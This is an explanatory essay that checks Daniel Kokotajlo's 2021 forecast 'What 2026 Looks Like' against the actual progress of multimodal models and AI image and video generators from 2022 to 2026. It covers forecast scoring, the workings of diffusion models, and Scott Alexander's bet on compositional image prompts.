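# "What 2026 Looks Like" on AI images and video, checked against DALL-E, Midjourney, Sora and Veo

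## What the 2021 post said about images and video

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, published on the online forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, is a year-by-year story about the future of AI from 2022 to 2026. It says very little about images and video. Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to train large models on pictures and film, but he did not forecast that people would soon be able to type a sentence and get back a picture or a film clip, as DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Sora and Veo later let them do.

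Kokotajlo wrote the first half of the story during a workshop and the second half, which he found harder, afterwards. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to the event, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI. It was held online on 25 and 26 June 2021. Participants would write "vignettes", plausible future histories of the world with a focus on AI, then read one another's, object to the implausible parts (for example, by asking whether the US government would step in at that point) and revise. In the LessWrong version, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, Kokotajlo named the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, as his employer and the supporter of the work.

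Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on year by year. He argued that authors usually start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards and aren't arranged to make a point. He had tried a cruder version a year before in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which described a button, built with Asya Bergal, that generates random futures. The user gives each possible development a probability for the next five years, presses the button, notes what comes up, revises the probabilities accordingly and presses again.

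Kokotajlo built each year on the one before, so a development he left out of 2022 had nothing to grow from in 2023 or 2024. He was trying to write the most realistic detailed story he could, not to list every coming invention. A critic should therefore treat a missing invention as an omission, not as an error like a wrong dated claim. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he asked anyone who held this against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

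### Training on images and producing them

Most of the AI systems in the post are transformers, the neural-network design behind GPT-3. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, image or sound, and learns which ones are relevant to which others. A text token is often a word or part of a word. Pictures need more preparation, and the first DALL-E, which OpenAI announced on 5 January 2021, shows how this was done at the time. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) explains that a separate network first compressed each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 codes. This gave 1,024 image tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. The caption added up to 256 more. The transformer received caption and picture as one sequence of up to 1,280 tokens and learned to predict them one after another. To make a new picture, it started from a caption and predicted the image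 tokens, which a decoder turned into pixels.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and in 2021 people used their count as a rough measure of the network's size. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and the first DALL-E has 12 billion.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and can be called multimodal whether it takes in images, produces them, or does both. OpenAI announced DALL-E and CLIP in January 2021. According to *Tell Me a Picture*, DALL-E generates images from written prompts, while CLIP classifies existing images. CLIP is an example of understanding, which means taking in an image or video and answering questions about it, and DALL-E is an example of generation, which means producing a new one. OpenAI presented both as steps towards understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote in a passage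 reproduced in Dynamically Typed's *DALL·E and CLIP* that the long-term aim of multimodal networks was to learn concepts from several kinds of data and so understand the world better.

OpenAI trained both models on pictures paired with text, but only DALL-E could generate images. So a forecast that companies will train transformers on images and video leaves open what those transformers will produce. They could generate images by learning to predict image tokens, as DALL-E did, or they could take in pictures and reply only in words, as many models do. The wording of the 2021 post fits either reading, so we have to judge from the uses Kokotajlo described which is closer to what he had in mind.

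### The passages, year by year

*What 2026 looks like* includes something relevant to images or video in each of its five years, though the connection is weak in some.

| Year | What happens in the story | Part that images or video play |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have transformers about the size of GPT-3, "trained on images, video, maybe audio too" | Training data; no mention of pictures as output |
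| 2023 | The largest multimodal transformers have about half a trillion parameters | The same, at greater size |
| 2024 | Large neural networks "read posts and view memes" in search of toxicity and hate speech | Input, for understanding |
| 2025 | A multimodal transformer becomes one component of a system that plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Training data; the output is play and negotiation |
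| 2026 | A custom AI avatar plays video games online with its user and chats about them | The game is the input; the output is play and conversation |

The post discusses images and video mainly in its passage on 2022. Kokotajlo predicted that training on pictures and film, together with fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), would produce models that "make GPT-3 look like GPT-1". The fine-tuning was meant to make them answer questions correctly and hold an engaging conversation. He did not describe anyone using a 2022 model to make a picture. In his account of 2023, the excitement is likewise about common sense, assistants and companions, and the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train. His figures for model size are not quite consistent. He gives half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and models "trillions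 of parameters big already" in 2025.

The post's closest thing to a visual product is the avatar of 2026, which can talk intelligently about a game while playing it. To do that, the avatar must follow the game, but the game supplies the moving pictures. Kokotajlo did not discuss how the avatar itself would look or whether an AI would draw it.

The details about propaganda are also about text, although propaganda fills much of 2024 and 2026 and is where one would most expect synthetic pictures. Russia uses language models to post more cheaply, publishers use them to write and test titles and opening paragraphs, and political campaigns train models on polling results to move opinion. In 2026 propagandists "pick and craft content" according to how their audience reacts. "Content" could include images, but Kokotajlo gave no example that does. This is a little surprising, because his 2020 list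 named both chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) as possible aids to online propaganda, and only the chatbots appear in the 2021 story.

The body of the post does not forecast a text-to-image or text-to-video product for any year. Kokotajlo also did not predict that such products would fail or come late.

### What a forecaster could have seen by August 2021

Image generation had already improved visibly by the time the post appeared. Earlier text-to-image systems had struggled to draw a recognisable giraffe or only one clock, as AI Weirdness' *What type of giraffe would you like today?* recalled. DALL-E could draw a single clock and vary its colour and shape. On the day DALL-E was announced, Willison (2021), in *5th January 2021*, called the examples astonishing and highlighted a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog. But DALL-E tended to mix up which colour belonged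 to which object as the number of objects grew, and rewording a caption without changing its meaning could ruin the result. For its interactive examples, OpenAI had DALL-E draw 512 pictures per caption and showed the 32 ranked highest by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The public could not use DALL-E, but OpenAI had released a version of CLIP, and hobbyists such as Ryan Murdock and Katherine Crowson built art tools around it. Their programs had an image generator make a picture, then repeatedly adjusted the generator's input to raise the picture's CLIP score. The results were often dreamlike and seldom realistic. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or video remains, were also advancing. In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that theirs beat the leading rival method on ImageNet,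 a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Video was much further behind, but the route to it was fairly clear. In a 2020 exchange about Image GPT, an earlier OpenAI model that completed pictures pixel by pixel, someone asked how hard it would be to do the same for video. The reply was that a video is just a very large image, so whatever works for images should work for video, with the compute needed growing with the number of frames. Networks at the time could already continue a clip for 25 frames at a resolution of 64 pixels. Using this reasoning, a forecaster could have predicted good pictures first and short films some years later, without inside knowledge.

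People who followed AI safety could easily have heard about DALL-E. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, mentioned DALL-E and CLIP in its newsletter, and Gwern (2021) put DALL-E at the top of a list of links on scaling up AI in *January 2021 News*. Kokotajlo was quicker than either, linking to OpenAI's announcement on the day it came out, in a post that still appears on LessWrong's *DALL-E* page. He wrote that DALL-E was cool but not very surprising after GPT-3 and Image GPT, and that he looked forward to seeing what a bigger version would do. He was most interested in its performance on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual intelligence test that involves completing patterns.

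That comment may partly explain the omission. Kokotajlo looked at an image generator and asked what it revealed about reasoning and the gains from size. Those questions mattered for the arrival of much more powerful AI, where his story was heading, and the market for the pictures was a side issue. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits the post, where multimodal training always makes the chatbots, assistants and game players more capable.

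### Images and video in the comments

Images came up more directly in the comments on the post. One reader was puzzled that a model with half a trillion parameters would cause such a stir in 2023, since it would be only about three times the size of GPT-3, while GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The reader suggested that Kokotajlo might be counting on better data or multimodality. Another reader doubted that several companies would have multimodal transformers as large as GPT-3 by 2022.

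The most specific forecasts came from Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, who answered the post with a dated list of his own. Five of its entries concern images or video:

- In 2023, models can reliably synthesise images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes that are realistic enough to fool people.
- In 2024, a major chatbot platform offers chatbots with video and audio personas.
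- Also in 2024, models match human accuracy at classifying videos on datasets such as Something Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling everyday objects.
- In the same year, image classifiers stay more than 85% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, even when an attacker slightly alters the pictures to mislead them.
- In 2025, better machine vision helps self-driving cars but does not make them work everywhere in the United States.

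Hendrycks had spent half an hour on the list and asked readers not to take any of it too seriously, but it was bolder about pictures than the post. Its 2023 entry forecasts image generation, with a year and a test that someone could run, which the post does not do. The forecast covers only ImageNet classes, which are fixed labels such as a breed of dog, and a model that draws convincing examples of all 1,000 might still be unable to draw a radish walking a dog. It was also a fairly short step from the diffusion results of that May, which used the same classes. The chatbot entry comes closest to forecasting generated video, but it concerns a face and voice for a conversation partner, not films made to order. The list does not really meet Kokotajlo's challenge either, since no story connects its guesses.

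Kokotajlo welcomed the list as exactly what he had hoped to inspire, but he tentatively disagreed on a few points. He doubted that models would grow to about 10 trillion parameters by 2023, as Hendrycks expected, and he thought AI would create more programming jobs than it destroyed in the short term. Hendrycks had assumed, as a rule of thumb, that video understanding is about ten years behind image understanding. Kokotajlo thought getting models to understand video would be easier than that. He did not comment on the entry about realistic images.

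## Scoring the forecast of large multimodal transformers

In his forecast for 2022, Kokotajlo expected OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind each to have a multimodal transformer about as large as GPT-3, trained on images and video. By the end of that year, DeepMind had announced a model that came close, while the others had published only much smaller ones. Models that fit the description better came out in 2023.

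### What counts as a hit

*What 2026 looks like* says the companies "have" these models, so a model announced before 31 December 2022 counts, even if the public could not use it. Audio is not required, because Kokotajlo wrote only "maybe audio too". Size is harder to judge. A model with 87.5 billion parameters, half as many as GPT-3, is about as small as the phrase "similar in size" allows. A model larger than GPT-3 would hardly count as a miss.

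On a strict reading, the forecast required all four companies to have a model with at least 87.5 billion parameters, trained on both images and video. On a loose reading, it required only one company to have such a model, which could be trained on images without video and have about 58 billion parameters, a third of GPT-3's count. The best candidate of 2022 falls between these two cut-offs, so the verdict depends a good deal on which cut-off is used.

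| Model | Company | Announced | Open to the public | Parameters | Size relative to GPT-3 | Visual training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | DeepMind | 28 April 2022 | No | 80 billion | 0.46 | Images and short videos |
| Gato | DeepMind | 12 May 2022 | No | 1.2 billion | 0.007 | Images, game screens, robot cameras |
| Parti | Google | 22 June 2022 | No | 20 billion | 0.11 | Images |
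| PaLM-E | Google | 6 March 2023 | No | 562 billion | 3.2 | Images, including robot cameras |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Text at once, image input from 25 September 2023 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Images; video undisclosed |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind | 6 December 2023 | Pro in December 2023, Ultra on 8 February 2024 | Undisclosed for Pro and Ultra | Unknown | Images and video |

### The models of 2022

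Flamingo is the best evidence for the forecast. DeepMind took an already trained language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and an already trained image network, and connected them by training about 10 billion new parameters while leaving both unchanged. One new component condenses the features of a picture or clip into 64 visual tokens, and extra layers inside the language model use those tokens as it generates text. The training data included about 27 million short videos with descriptions. Flamingo accepts pictures, video and text but outputs only text.

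At 80 billion parameters, Flamingo passes the loose test eight months early but is slightly too small to pass the strict one. The size requirement is a little unfair, because DeepMind had shown a month earlier that most large language models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Its Chinchilla model, trained on far more text per parameter, beat GPT-3 at less than half the size. If Kokotajlo was using size as a proxy for ability, Flamingo was comparable to GPT-3.

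The other models of 2022 are much further from the forecast. Gato was a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it was about 146 times smaller than GPT-3. DeepMind kept it small so that it could respond fast enough to control a real robot. Google's Parti predicted image tokens from a caption, much like the first DALL-E, and had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Parti does show that "multimodal transformer" could mean a model that produces pictures. Meta, formerly Facebook, had built OPT, a text model as large as GPT-3, but its model for both text and images, CM3, had only 13 billion parameters.

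OpenAI announced no large multimodal transformer in 2022, but it later disclosed that it had finished training GPT-4's image-reading version that year. The forecast concerns what the companies would have, so OpenAI may well have met its part of it on time without announcing it. However, it has never published the model's size or said whether the training data included video.

The strict forecast failed, mainly because it said that all four companies would have such models. Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team in April 2023, which left three companies to check. Meta was the slowest. Its Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters in total and was trained on text, images and video, came out on 5 April 2025, 27 months after the deadline, although Meta had described a 405-billion-parameter model with image input in July 2024. A reader of the 2021 post had doubted that several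 companies would have such models by 2022, and was right.

### The objection in late 2022

Kokotajlo had expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, with a giant multimodal transformer as one component of the player. Meta AI (2022) announced a Diplomacy-playing AI, Cicero, on 22 November 2022. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero*, Cicero scored more than double the human average over 40 anonymous online games and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

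Cicero came about three years early, but Meta did not build it the way Kokotajlo described, and it did not need a model that could process images. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes it as a strategic model that chooses moves and a dialogue model that talks to the other players. Lawrence Chan put the dialogue model at 2.7 billion parameters, about 1/65 the size of GPT-3, and listed the filters and planning methods that Meta had added around it.

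In the same discussion, one participant warned against using Cicero to argue that AI was progressing faster than in Kokotajlo's story. The participant wrote that giant multimodal transformers had not arrived and that GPT-3 was not obsolete, since its variant text-davinci-002 was still the best model available to outside developers. The participant granted that some private models were better. Kokotajlo also got credit for foreseeing "bureaucracies", his word for several model calls working together on one task.

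The objection is right about announced GPT-3-sized models and about what the public could use. It is too dismissive of Flamingo, which had been public knowledge for seven months. Its point about text-davinci-002 was also soon out of date, because OpenAI released a successor on 28 November and ChatGPT two days later.

When a commenter under the 2021 post suggested that the forecasts for 2022 were "just a touch over the mark", Kokotajlo partly agreed. He answered that there was little reason left to use the original GPT-3, and that people had been crediting it with the work of its improved successor, GPT-3.5. But he admitted that the models open to the public at the end of 2022 were somewhat weaker than he had expected when he wrote the story. In another comment, he wrote that he had felt mildly bad about centring the story on chatbots until the reception of ChatGPT convinced him that things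 were basically on trend.

Kokotajlo credited the leap beyond GPT-3 to multimodal training together with fine-tuning, but ChatGPT supports only the fine-tuning half of that explanation. OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model on demonstrations and human ratings of its answers, and at launch it worked only with text. Fine-tuning was enough to create the excitement he had foreseen, without multimodal training.

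### Half a trillion parameters in 2023

The forecast for 2023 was more accurate on size. Kokotajlo expected the largest multimodal transformers to have about half a trillion parameters, and Google's PaLM-E, announced that March, has 562 billion, 12% more. Google built it by combining PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, with an image network of 22 billion. PaLM-E converts pictures and robot sensor readings into the same kind of internal representation as words, then writes answers or step-by-step plans for a robot.

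The delay on the 2022 forecast was short: PaLM-E, which accepts images and is larger than GPT-3, appeared about two months after the deadline. GPT-4 followed eight days later. OpenAI demonstrated it turning a photograph of a hand-drawn sketch into a working web page, but most users didn't get image input until late September, nearly nine months after the deadline. Gemini came eleven months late and best fits the forecast's description of the training data, because Google trained it on text, images, audio and video together from the start. Google published parameter counts only for the small Nano versions (1.8 and 3.25 billion), so nobody outside the company can compare Gemini Ultra's size with GPT-3's.

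The rest of the 2023 sentence fits PaLM-E poorly. Kokotajlo expected the biggest models to take a year to train, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use a significant share of the output of Nvidia and other chip makers. Google had trained PaLM in roughly two months on its own chips. GPT-4 fits the cost forecast better. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing training costs above $100 million. The forecast therefore comes true only if PaLM-E is counted for size and GPT-4 for cost.

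Kokotajlo told Collier that he had estimated model sizes by extending recent trends, using work by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the cost of training powerful AI. This worked well for a year or two. After that, the leading companies stopped publishing parameter counts, which made his later figures hard to check.

### The 2025 evaluation

The fullest scoring of the post is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, published on LessWrong on 24 February 2025. The evaluator picked out everything in the sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could count as a meaningful prediction and gave each one two scores, using a method from a report by the research group Arb on the track records of well-known futurists.

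Correctness runs from 0 to 2: 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: the consensus of experts
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Multiplying the two marks gives a "smartness" score, so a forecaster gains little from stating the obvious. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness. Arb's figures for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov were 0.82 and 2.50, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the evaluator called the comparison somewhat unfair.

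| Year | Predictions | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| Totals as printed | 35 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The printed totals are wrong. The three printed categories add up to 33, the number of predictions the evaluator reported elsewhere, but the yearly rows add up to 35. A commenter spotted the mistake but gave the grand total as 37, which is also wrong. The reported average doesn't quite match either set of figures, since the mean correctness is 1.34 using the rows and 1.39 using the printed categories. These differences are too small to change the overall result. Between 54% and 58% of the predictions were fully right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

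The marks are a bigger source of uncertainty. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, commented on the first version and prompted some changes, but he did not review every prediction carefully or endorse every score. Readers also disagreed with some of the marks. The evaluator thought the forecast of fading excitement in 2024 was among the worst, but one commenter found it completely accurate.

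The evaluation quotes the half-trillion sentence as an example of a prediction, but its text doesn't judge the multimodal claims separately. The evaluator also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, extract the predictions, and counted it as an error when the model merged size, cost and training time into one forecast. This supports judging the parts of the sentence separately.

Two assessments of the forecast for 2024 conflict. The evaluator ranked "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models that year, and he agreed. Neither assessment is certain because so many model sizes are undisclosed.

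### Understanding video

The forecast included training on video, but a model trained on video may still not understand it well. Dan Hendrycks's 2021 list offers a sharper test of understanding. He expected models to match human accuracy by 2024 on datasets such as Something Something V2. Its clips fall into 174 categories, many of which depend on movement, so a single frame is often not enough to identify the category. A model must tell whether an object is pushed from left to right or from right to left, and whether someone puts something into a cup or only pretends to.

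Progress on this dataset was slow. VideoMAE labelled about 75% of the clips correctly in March 2022. InternVideo2, from a group led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reached about 77% two years later, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 scored about the same in June 2025. The dataset's leaderboards compare models only with one another, so they don't show exactly how far these scores fall short of human accuracy. Some categories overlap enough that people would disagree about them too. Still, the best models mislabelled more than a fifth of the clips, and there is no good case that Hendrycks's date was right.

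General-purpose models improved much faster at following long films. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could process about an hour of video at once. Google demonstrated it on a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film, asking about small details and when they appeared. Gemini 2.5 could handle about three hours if it stored each frame in less detail. Kokotajlo had told Hendrycks that video understanding would be easier than a ten-year lag behind images implied, and he seems to have been right about answering questions on a film's content.

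These results are compatible because the two tasks need different information. Gemini 1.5 processed one frame per second, which is enough to find a scene in a film. But a hand can push a cup across a table between two frames, and the model would have to infer how the cup got there.

### The cost of playing video games together

Long video is also expensive, which was a problem for the most visual product in Kokotajlo's story, the 2026 companion that plays video games with its user. He told Collier he hadn't considered how many visual tokens most games would require, especially real-time ones. He had reasoned that AI could already play games, so a company could simply add some to the training data. He now thought the feature would be very costly and bring in little, since OpenAI's revenue would hardly change if it announced that ChatGPT could play Minecraft with people. He said he should have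 done more "napkin math" about the business side.

Gemini 1.5 used 258 tokens per frame, or about 929,000 tokens for an hour of video at one frame per second. A game running at 30 frames per second would produce nearly 28 million tokens an hour if the model processed every frame. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, about 43 minutes of play would use up a $20 monthly subscription. Processing two frames per second would cut the cost to under $2 an hour. That might be enough for chess or a slow building game, but in a fast game the companion would be half a second behind.

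Games also mattered less for training than Kokotajlo had expected. In his story, companies turn multimodal transformers into capable assistants by training them on more and more games. In the interview he called this "totally wrong" as an account of how AI agents came about, because developers had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. In an earlier reply under the 2025 evaluation, a commenter who was evidently Kokotajlo wrote that video games were the main thing he would change in his forecasts for 2025 and 2026, both as a product feature and as a training environment.

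## Generated images from DALL-E 2 to 2026

Kokotajlo made no forecast about AI-generated images in "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021). *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November 2026 people were creating 4 billion a week with OpenAI's models alone, or about one for every two people on Earth. Anyone who checks the 2021 post has to decide how to score this large omission.

### How to score an omission

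A strict checker could count the omission as a miss, because the development was large and foreseeable. The first DALL-E was seven months old when the post appeared, and Dan Hendrycks put realistic images on his own list after half an hour's thought. But this rule relies on hindsight, since a critic in 2026 knows which inventions mattered and can always find one that a five-year story lacks. A fair critic would also have to credit Kokotajlo for the technologies he rightly ignored, which nobody has listed.

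A lenient checker could leave the omission unscored, because a story is not a list of everything that will happen. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is certain to get many things wrong, since it makes far more claims than a forecast of one event by one date. It seems harsh to penalise him for not making even more. But if omissions go unscored, a forecaster can protect an average score by avoiding difficult subjects.

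The checker could also score what the story implies. In *What 2026 looks like*, companies train large transformers on text, images and video, then adapt them for conversation, errands and games. If this extends to generating pictures, people would get them from the same model they chat with rather than from a separate art program. The history of releases can confirm or refute that. But Kokotajlo never made the claim himself, so a sympathetic reader could infer more from the word "multimodal" than he meant.

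Reviewers have not scored generated images, apparently without discussing the choice. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scores only statements that appear in the text. Collier's interview covers bots, propaganda and the cost of visual tokens, but not generated pictures. Scott Alexander listed the post's errors in April 2025 in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, while he was helping Kokotajlo with a sequel. His list does not include generated images. It says that the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, that AI beat humans at Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and that the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

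Alexander also praised the post by a broader standard, as he thought a reader who didn't check the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". A history of AI from 2021 to 2025 that leaves out AI pictures has an obvious gap. It is fairest to count this omission against the post as an account of the period, but not in its accuracy score, since Kokotajlo made no claim about them to check.

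### Releases from 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo predicted that the AI products people paid for in 2022 would be chatbots, but image generators came first. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 opened to the public between July and September, before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. Google also had two strong image models, Imagen and Parti, but kept them private. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* says Imagen was announced in May 2022 and Parti in June. Alexander needed Google's permission to have his prompts run on them.

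| Model | Company | Announced | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022, without a waiting list |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | Invited testers only before July 2022 | 12 July 2022, as an open beta |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | 10 August 2022 | 22 August 2022, as a free download |
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | 20 September 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o image generation | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 |
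| Nano Banana | Google | 26 August 2025 | Same day |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 20 November 2025 | Same day |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Same day |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Google | By 1 July 2026 | By 1 July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | Same day |
| Images 2.6 | OpenAI | 4 November 2026 | Same day |

When OpenAI launched Images 2.0, chief executive Sam Altman compared the improvement over the company's first GPT image model to the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-5 (Willison, 2026). This was a sales pitch with no measurement behind it. The later releases of 2026 were largely about speed, price and editing. In *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*, Abdullahi (2026) described Google's model as a faster, cheaper one for producing images in bulk. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promised up to 50% less waiting than with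 Images 2.0 and reported usage of more than 3 billion images a week. Eight weeks later it reported 4 billion.

### How a diffusion model turns a caption into a picture

Most of the early products in the table are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a picture with a caption and mix it with random noise:

noisy picture = a × original picture + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. It repeats this for many millions of pictures at all levels of noise.

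To make a new picture, the program works in the other direction:

1. It fills a grid with pure random noise.
2. The network predicts which part of the grid is noise, given the caption.
3. The program removes some of the predicted noise.
4. It repeats the prediction and removal, typically 20 to 50 times, until a clean picture is left.

The caption alone has a rather weak influence, so most systems amplify it. At each step the network makes one prediction with the caption and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

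guided prediction = prediction without caption + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

If w is 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the caption. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, which makes the picture match the caption more closely but reduces variety.

Stable Diffusion also saves computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values. A separate network compresses these to 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer, and a decoder turns the finished result back into pixels.

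This process can use transformers to handle the caption and to remove the noise. In Stable Diffusion, a transformer taken from CLIP converts the caption into lists of numbers. The network that removes the noise has a different design that mainly compares neighbouring parts of the picture, but it uses the caption through attention, the core mechanism of a transformer. In later systems such as Stable Diffusion 3, announced in 2024, a transformer also removes the noise.

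The original Stable Diffusion had just under a billion parameters in its noise-removing network and text encoder combined, about 1/180 as many as GPT-3, and people could run it on a good home computer. "What 2026 Looks Like" follows the largest and most expensive models. A forecaster who looked only at those would have missed the kind of system that made AI pictures popular.

### From separate generators to chat models

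When OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, the chatbot wrote a detailed caption and passed it to a separate diffusion model. With GPT-4o in 2025, the chat model generated the image itself. OpenAI described this method as autoregressive, meaning that the model predicts the parts of a picture one after another, as the first DALL-E did. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's full design, and diffusion may still help produce the final pixels.

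Google also moved image generation into Gemini, its general-purpose model family. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes the image models as "built on Gemini". The site's menu lists Nano Banana next to Gemini and puts Veo, for video, and Lyria, for music, in a group of specialised models. In the menu on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite*, that group still includes Imagen, Google's older image generator.

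This brought reality closer to the post. A user in 2026 can show a chat model a photograph, discuss it, ask for a new version and correct the result in ordinary language, using the kind of general multimodal model Kokotajlo described. But he expected such models to exist by the end of 2022, and GPT-4o's image generation came out 27 months later. Small specialised generators dominated the years between. Under the rule that scores implications, he therefore gets partial credit for the eventual state of image generation but no credit for the path it took.

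### The bet on complex prompts

Alexander's $100 bet with a reader called Vitor in June 2022 gives a dated measure of how well image models follow instructions. DALL-E 2 was poor at compositionality, or combining the right objects, properties and positions. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research, while Vitor thought solving them would require a real understanding of the world.

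They agreed on five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman standing in a library while a raven on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth
- in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who holds a fox with lipstick on
- as pixel art, a cathedral where a farmer holds a red basketball

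The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail for at least three of the prompts. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
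| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A LessWrong user |
| 1 June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander declared victory after three months, based on Imagen's pictures. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, then had ten raters check them. Only the cat prompt clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so robots had replaced them. Twenty raters also compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts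 and DALL-E 2 on two, a much closer result than Alexander's score of three to nil. Alexander withdrew his claim.

Progress over the next 16 months was uneven. When five raters judged DALL-E 3's pictures, Surge AI counted nine correct cats out of ten, two correct farmers, and no correct pictures for the other three prompts. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures passed. Many people who did make forecasts about images after seeing DALL-E 2 had been too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that 85 forecasters together put the chance of a model satisfying Chen in 2023 at 90%, and prediction markets put it at 62%.

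Imagen 3 may have met the bet's terms six months before the deadline. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted only the raven image as a failure, while Alexander also counted the fox. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run. GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Alexander dated the model's release to May 2025, but its image generation had been available since March. He won the bet, but it took about three years, not the "few months" he had originally expected.

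The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted the result but not the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public since 2022, so companies could have trained on them or on similar examples. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus tried a new prompt, asking GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the man had both arms and the bear had only two heads. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

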